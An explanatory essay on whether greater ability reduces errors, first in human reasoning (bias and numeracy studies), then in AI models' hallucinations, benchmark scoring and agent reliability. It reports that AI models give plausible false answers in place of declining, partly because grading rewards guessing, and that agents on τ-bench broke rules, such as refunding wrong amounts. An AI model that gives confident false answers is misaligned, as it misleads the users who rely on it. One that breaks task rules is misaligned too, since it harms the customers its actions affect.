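### Knowing, noticing and overriding

A standard puzzle shows how an able person can make an easy mistake. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 on its own. The ball costs 5 cents. A person needs three things to get such problems right, according to Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*:

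1. Knowledge of the relevant rule, which he calls "mindware". Here it is simple algebra.
2. Detection, which means noticing that the first answer might be wrong.
3. Override, which means holding back the first answer and working out a better one.

Intelligence should help most with the third step, overriding the first answer, because this requires holding several things in mind at once. Suppose 90% of people know the rule, 30% of those notice the problem, and 90% of those who notice complete the override. Then 24% get the right answer. If everyone who noticed the problem completed the override, this would rise to 27%, whereas raising the share who notice to 80% would raise it to 65%. So if this account is right, intelligence will have little effect on problems where people don't suspect their first answer.

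Several studies support parts of this account. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven bias tasks. People did better if they had higher reasoning ability, were less confident in their answers, or needed more confidence before acting on a decision. The last two traits should make people check their first answers more often. *Heuristics and biases* found that even the most able people solved few of its probability problems if they had little inclination to reflect.

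Tests of cognitive reflection use puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. According to *The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking*, general ability explains only a modest share of the differences in people's biases, while reflection scores predict biases more consistently. But these puzzles also require arithmetic, so a high score reflects a mixture of mathematical skill and willingness to check one's answers.

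Thompson (2018) challenges the idea that more able people do better mainly by overriding their first answers. Their first answers may be better to begin with. Someone who has solved many problems like the bat-and-ball problem may immediately think of the correct answer, 5 cents, and have nothing to override. This seems likely for well-practised rules, and it would mean that a correct answer doesn't prove that someone thought carefully.

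If knowledge and detection matter, teaching should reduce some errors without making anyone more intelligent. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, 2026) tested a class that taught five rules of reasoning, including ignoring sunk costs, and found benefits that lasted at least 16 months. Telling people to slow down seems to do less. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020), a study of 1,706 people, found that slow thinking helped slightly at most, and that making people answer quickly had a larger, harmful effect.

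### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication, such as tests of cognitive ability and reflection, had larger blind spots.

A *New Yorker* article presented the study as showing that smart people are more prone to biases in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, corrects this by quoting the paper, which states that most biases are less common among more able people, although the blind spot was an exception.

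An intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average may therefore be right about some biases, such as denominator neglect, but the claim has no such support for myside bias. In the 2012 study, people with larger blind spots were generally no less biased on the tests than people with smaller ones, so an observer could learn almost nothing from their confidence. A colleague's past decisions are better evidence of immunity to a bias than the colleague's own claim, even if the colleague is clever.

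### Numeracy and political data

The best-known evidence that ability can harm reasoning is an experiment on gun control. Kahan (2017) describes how 1,111 American adults took a nine-question test of numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers) and then interpreted the results of a made-up study. The study was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

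Suppose 223 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream were less likely to get better (75%) than those who didn't (84%), but the cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest number. Overall, 59% of the participants gave the wrong answer.

Numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, their advantage depended on which side the correct answer favoured. Kahan compared people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. The table shows how much more likely the first group was to interpret the handgun data correctly.

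| The correct answer | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported their side | 21 percentage points | 32 percentage points |
| Went against their side | 3 percentage points | 11 percentage points |

The two figures in the bottom row are within the range of chance. The more numerate group was more divided. Its members were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for the less numerate group. Kahan's explanation is that people accept the obvious answer if they like it and look harder only if they don't, and that numerate people are better at finding another answer when they look.

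Even if this result is right, it doesn't show that numerate people made more errors, because they did at least as well as the less numerate group in all four comparisons. Numeracy increased the disagreement between the two sides because it removed errors unevenly.

Kahan also questions whether these answers are errors by the person's own standard. One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on gun laws, but that citizen can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. An opinion that fits the group but not the data may therefore serve the person's interests. That might explain why people hold such beliefs, but anyone who relies on their reading of the data will still be misled.

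Later studies have mostly failed to find that numerate people are more biased. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated the effect, six studies that failed to, and three with mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five political topics on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original authors agreed was suitable.

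Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But a given increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11 percentage points whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the more numerate half even tended to show less political bias than the less numerate half (2 points versus 19).

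*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from three studies with 2,799 participants. People were more often right when the data suited their politics, but this bias was unrelated to numeracy, and statistical training didn't reduce it. People often gave invalid reasons for the answers that suited their politics, which suggests that they hadn't found them by careful calculation. That undermines Kahan's explanation, in which numerate people find such answers by calculating correctly.

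### Telling true headlines from false ones

The largest body of evidence on politics and reasoning concerns news headlines. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. Of their 256,337 judgements, 68% were correct.

Sultan and colleagues separated discrimination, or how well someone tells true headlines from false ones, from a general readiness to call headlines true. An error rate combines the two. Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones but also reject all the true ones.

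People with higher cognitive reflection scores were clearly better at discrimination. The average discrimination score was 1.19, where 0 means no better than guessing. Each additional unit of cognitive reflection added 0.66 to that score. Formal education had no clear effect on discrimination.

Reflective people also favoured headlines that matched their politics slightly more than other people did. People's readiness to call a headline true rose by 0.29 when the headline matched their politics, and each unit of reflection added 0.16 to this increase. Combining the estimates suggests that reflective people are much better at rejecting false headlines, including ones that favour their own side, but hardly any better at accepting true headlines that favour the other side.

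This is the best current evidence that ability can strengthen a bias, but the effect is small. Sultan and colleagues advise caution for that reason, and note that studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent British study, collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people, but found that on political topics reflection was more likely to reduce bias than to increase it. Overall, ability seems to make people more accurate about politics without making them much more impartial.

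Ability also helps people recognise nonsense. PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* describes a meta-analysis of studies that asked people to judge impressive-sounding but empty statements. People with lower ability were more easily impressed.

### Forecasts and estimates

Forecasting tournaments test judgement on real events, using questions that aren't designed to mislead. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. People with higher intelligence scores made more accurate forecasts. So did people who knew more about politics, were more open-minded, or updated their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

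The participants were more intelligent than average, so the tournament probably understates how much intelligence matters across the whole population. It still shows that a forecaster's habits and training matter too, and an employer can change those more easily than intelligence.

Intelligence also seems to help people predict how long they will live. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, describes a study in which people with higher IQs had more realistic expectations of their lifespan. Wealth or schooling might explain this, since both are linked to IQ and may affect what people know about their health. The study, *IQ, genes, and miscalibrated expectations* (2025), therefore also compared people by genetic variants linked to IQ, which wealth and schooling can't alter, and found the same pattern. This makes it more plausible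 that intelligence itself improves the predictions, although some of the variants may also affect health or personality.

People who make smaller errors can still err more predictably in one direction. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* studied problems in which people must combine new evidence with a base rate, which is how common something is to begin with. For example, a positive test for a rare disease is often a false alarm. People with high reflection scores were closer to the correct answers overall, but their average error was −11.9, compared with −0.7 for people with low scores, whose overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

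These results are compatible because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. The more reflective people made smaller errors that tended to be in the same direction, like the agent whose estimates for 1,000 stars were always 1% too high. The foreseeable-error claim therefore fails on these problems, since the better reasoners made the more predictable errors. They may have consistently applied the same imperfect rule while others guessed.

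### Should rationality have its own test?

If intelligence tests miss some reasoning errors, it might make sense to test for those errors directly. Stanovich and his colleagues proposed this in their book *The Rationality Quotient*, which Makay (2019) discusses in *Book Review*. They argue that rationality is separate from intelligence and so needs its own test. On such a test, an investor with a high IQ who keeps putting money into a failing business would get a low score for the relevant skill.

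The main objection to testing rationality separately is that the test would largely measure intelligence again. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports research suggesting that irrationality may just be another sign of lower intelligence. But two traits can share genetic causes and still need to be measured separately, as height and weight do.

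*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and rationality in a sample of 331 people, after allowing for noise in the tests. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves about 70% of the variance in rationality unexplained. Someone whose intelligence is one standard deviation above average would still have about a 26% chance of being below average in rationality.

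Burgoyne also found that a common ability explained performance on only some of the rationality tests, which is a problem for a single rationality score. A test made up of puzzles like the bat and ball should give consistent scores, but it will overlap heavily with intelligence. Adding tests of sunk costs and myside bias would reduce the overlap, but if people who avoid one of these errors are no better at avoiding the other, averaging the two scores would not measure how well someone avoids either.

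Separate scores avoid this problem and are more useful for predicting particular errors. A bank worried about managers who won't abandon failing projects could test how they respond to sunk costs. It could give each manager several realistic cases, but only one version of each. It would also have to check the scores against the managers' later decisions, because doing well on written cases doesn't guarantee that they will cancel their own failing projects.

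## Do more capable AI models give fewer wrong answers?

More capable AI models usually give more right answers, but they don't always give fewer wrong ones, because a model can also decline to answer. If a model starts guessing when it used to say "I don't know", it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It might give false answers to the other 40, or it might say "I don't know" to all of them. If anything other than a correct answer counts as an error, the error rate is 40% in both cases. If only false answers count, it is 40% in the first case and 0% in the second.

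Most published scores count only right answers, and these scores have risen fast. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-checked questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model got 8% right. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike the earlier model, Fable 5.2 could use tools, but the improvement is too large for tools alone to explain. Stanford HAI (2026) found a gain of 30 percentage points in one year. The score doesn't separate the questions Fable 5.2 got wrong from those it declined to answer.

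### From declining to answering wrongly

In 2024 *Nature* published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, some of whom later developed the scales for rating what a task demands. They compared models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly published BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included those that changed the subject as well as those that openly declined to answer.

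Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, gave more right answers. But early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right.

The models did better on questions people find easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, considers this mismatch with human expectations a main concern. Someone who has watched a model solve a hard problem will probably not check its answer to an easy one.

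The title slightly overstates the results. The larger models were right more often, but they were less reliable in the sense that their failures were harder to notice and avoid. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

### How training produces false answers

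*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models give plausible but false answers, which it calls hallucinations. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this tends to produce errors even if every statement in the text is true:

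1. Any language model can serve as a judge of truth. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and rejects it otherwise.
2. Test this judge on an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones.
3. The rate at which the model itself produces false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate.

If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model produces will be false. The exact result subtracts two corrections, which are small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities roughly match how often things appear in the text.

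Birthdays are hard to predict because no pattern connects them to anything else. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species there, the next butterfly caught has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear at all.

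Greater ability does prevent other errors, though no amount of reasoning would reveal a stranger's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Hallucinations aren't inevitable, though. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. But pretraining rewards models for imitating ordinary text, which such a program does badly.

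### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare it with other models on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. The size of the penalty follows from the rule for declining risky tasks. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* is

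$$\text{penalty} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a 75% threshold, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns it an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

The table compares two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

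| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If the guessing model improves until it knows 80 answers, it will get 85 right and 15 wrong. That is half as many wrong answers as before, but the model that declines to guess still gives none, even though it knows less.

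The calculation proves that ordinary grading favours guessing, but it doesn't show how much of real models' guessing results from such grading. The remedy works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. That seems achievable, at least on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, though less well after reinforcement learning.

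Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, bases 10% of its main index on right answers to a knowledge test and 5% on avoiding wrong answers on the same test. But another 10% comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for declining to answer.

### Right and wrong answers in current models

That knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models get no tools and are instructed that declining is better than answering wrongly. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident.

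Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general capability didn't reliably predict its factual knowledge or how well it avoided wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. A model that gets 95% right and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong. The table therefore converts the published scores into shares of all questions. The figures for the newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, date from the start of November 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2.

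| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
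| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Models that give more right answers don't consistently give more or fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Haiku, a smaller model, and also more than twice as many wrong ones. Fable 5 gave about four times as many right answers as Haiku and the same share of wrong ones.

The clearest case is Google's update from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of right answers hardly changed, but the share of wrong ones fell from 40% to 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the drop in the hallucination rate as 38 percentage points. Developers can evidently make a model decline to answer more often while it still gets about as many questions right.

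A model that can answer few questions correctly can still avoid wrong answers by declining to answer the rest. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. On the November leaderboard, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, a far more capable model.

The shift that Zhou and colleagues described still occurs in some 2026 models but not in others. Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 and gave slightly more wrong answers. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 also answered more often than its predecessor when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 percentage points to 50%. Google's recent models have moved the other way. AA-Omniscience leaves out easy questions, so it can't show whether current models still get them wrong.

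### When a model has to choose a number

Some decisions don't allow "I don't know" as an answer. A newsvendor, for example, has to decide how many papers to order before knowing how many customers will come. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave a version of this problem to the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small LLaMA-8B, in runs of 15 rounds with feedback after each.

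Each item sold for 12 francs, and leftovers were worthless. In the main version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The most profitable order is the one that demand will stay within with a probability of

$$\frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}}$$

If an item costs 3 francs, this is 75%, so the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, this is 25%, so the best order is 75. People tend to order too close to the middle in both cases, and the models did too. The table gives average orders. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000.

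| | Cost of 3 francs (best order: 225) | Cost of 9 francs (best order: 75) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

With expensive items, GPT-4 ordered 100 too many, while people ordered 59 too many on average. GPT-4's order of 175 would lose about 84 francs a round on average. People's average order would earn about 46, and the best order would earn about 114.

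The data don't show that smarter models are generally more likely to act irrationally, as CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* claims they were. Liu and colleagues make a narrower claim, regarding GPT-4 as the most sophisticated of the three models and calling the result a "paradox of intelligence". With cheap items, GPT-4 came closest to the best order and LLaMA-8B was furthest away. In another version, the researchers supplied the formula and made demand so high that no sensible order could lose money. LLaMA-8B then missed the best order by as much as 11%, GPT-4 by about 1% and GPT-4o by about 0.1%. It is also doubtful that GPT-4 was the more capable of the two OpenAI models, since GPT-4o was newer and did at least as well on most standard tests.

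GPT-4 often worked out the best order and then chose a different one to "manage risk", even when there was no risk of a loss. People who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong make the opposite mistake of sticking with a bad first answer.

The models also chased recent demand, although one round's demand gave no information about the next. In one set of runs, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand after each of its largest misses, while people did so about 17% of the time.

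All three models are now old. Zhi Chen, one of the researchers, told the business school that biases persist in newer models, partly for different reasons, but the school's article includes no figures.

### When extra capability means fewer wrong answers

If a model has to answer every question, each additional right answer replaces a wrong one. A model that can decline may give more of both if it also becomes more willing to guess. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), these changes cancelled out in the overall score. If Fable 5.1 had kept Fable 5's hallucination rate, wrong answers would have fallen from 22% to about 21% instead of rising to 24%.

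How much a more capable model improves also depends on what causes the errors. Better reasoning should help with miscounted letters and faulty calculations, though the newsvendor results suggest checking that the final answer matches the calculation. A model that hasn't learned an obscure fact needs to look it up or decline to answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that involved searching the web, but only 35% lower on questions it had to answer from memory.

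A user choosing between models should therefore consider how much harm a wrong answer would do. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. A programmer whose tests catch most bad answers might still prefer Fable 5.1, but someone looking up a drug interaction with no way to check the answer should prefer Carbon.

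## Does higher accuracy make AI agents dependable?

Higher accuracy makes AI agents more dependable, but usually by less than their scores suggest. Over about two years of new models, agents got much better at completing tasks but only slightly better at getting the same result every time. A high success rate on short tasks can also be a poor guide to performance on long ones, because a 1% chance of error at each step is enough to ruin most 100-step jobs.

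### Two agents with the same success rate

Running each task several times can distinguish a steady agent, which always solves the same tasks, from an erratic one, which has the same chance of solving each task on every run. Suppose both agents have an average success rate of 70%. If a user runs each task five times, the erratic agent succeeds at least once on 99.8% of the tasks but succeeds all five times on only 17% of them. For the steady agent, both figures are 70%.

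Which agent is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can rerun the erratic agent until its program passes, and get nearly every task done. An airline that lets an agent decide refunds can't do this, because each customer gets one answer. Two customers with identical claims may therefore get different answers.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI agents, aims to run each of its software tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at that last group, then over five attempts it would succeed every time on 34% of all the tasks and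 at least once on 66%. An agent with a 50% chance at every task would succeed every time on 3% and at least once on 97%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that an agent's runs of the same METR task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has solved one of these tasks once is therefore more likely to solve it again than its average success rate suggests.

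A score that counts only the questions a system answers correctly on every attempt is also incomplete. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

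### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)². They applied this measure and eleven others to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

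Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model judged how serious the agent's failures were and whether the agent had broken any rules.

| Property | What the researchers measured | Result in newer models |
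| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | How much of its success rate the agent kept | Already high in most models |
| Robustness to rewording | How much of its success rate the agent kept | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matched the success rate | Clear improvement |
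| Telling successes from failures | Whether confidence was higher on tasks the agent got right | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

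On GAIA, newer models give users a better idea of how many results will be wrong, but not of which ones to check.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to do a task, so their runs vary more. Their consistency score may also contribute, because a model that fails consistently scores high. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task scores 0.81, the same as one that succeeds on 95%, while one that succeeds on 50% scores 0. A model that gradually improves from never solving a task to always solving it will therefore become less consistent before it becomes more so. A small model's high consistency is little reason to use it unless it also succeeds.

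The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them small, and the researchers tested each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They also used an AI judge to assess safety, and they switched off random sampling, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the most capable. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

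### Would enough ability make reliability redundant?

Until agents are perfect, two with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can use them. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also calibrated if it reports complete certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures of reliability would be redundant for such an agent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

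The table shows how quickly one of these differences shrinks. It gives the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts.

| Average success rate | Erratic agent (equal chance on every task) | Steady agent (always solves the same tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 17% | 70% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

The objection is fairly strong for a fixed set of tasks, since at 99% accuracy it hardly matters which kind of agent the user has. But people tend to give an agent harder work as it improves, and on harder work the difference is large again. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle requests that customers phrase differently.

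How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. Even the models that lead capability rankings may still need that review. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

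### How small errors add up

If a job has many steps and any error ruins it, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a given chance of success:

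$$\text{number of steps} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{required chance of success})}{\ln(\text{success rate per step})}$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. The better agent would lead by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it can do jobs ten times as long. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make an agent far more dependable on long tasks, even when progress on short tests seems to have stalled.

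The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's results. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is called a constant hazard, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

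$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,\text{task length} / \text{50\% horizon}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ord's model would give that agent an 80% horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

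The model also predicts that the 99% horizon will reach a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, the wait for reliable agents is more than three and a half years. At the four-month doubling time in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is about two years.

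### Do real agents have a half-life?

The model is a useful first guess, but it fits METR's measurements less well than Ord first thought. It predicts that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they were four to six times shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

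Agents do better on long tasks than the model predicts. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If doubling a task's length squared the chance of success, they would have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. They completed 35%. The longer tasks that researchers delegated may have differed in kind from the shorter ones, though, which would affect the comparison.

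Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis that adds one more number, k, to the formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,(\text{task length} / \text{50\% horizon})^k}$$

A k of 1 gives the original half-life model. For AI agents, a k of about 0.6 fits best, so the success rate falls faster at first and more slowly later. With that value, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to the measured 25. But it lowers the predicted 99% horizon from 2 minutes to about 7 seconds.

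Neither of those 99% figures is very trustworthy. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the revised formula's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The measurements therefore don't show how long a job an agent can do at the reliability much real work requires.

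The revised formula also doesn't prove that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. The agent completes about 47% of the tasks that take 100 minutes and about 44% of those that take 200. Its success rate falls only slightly between the two lengths, even though the risk stays constant within every task.

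Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding twice at a task should be as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the most capable models in METR's data, succeeding twice was typically as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means either that the risk rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human working time. The evidence isn't firm, because no leading model in the newer data clearly showed the effect when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

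Human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, meaning the same chance of failure in each minute of human working time, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on less than 4% of 30-minute ones.

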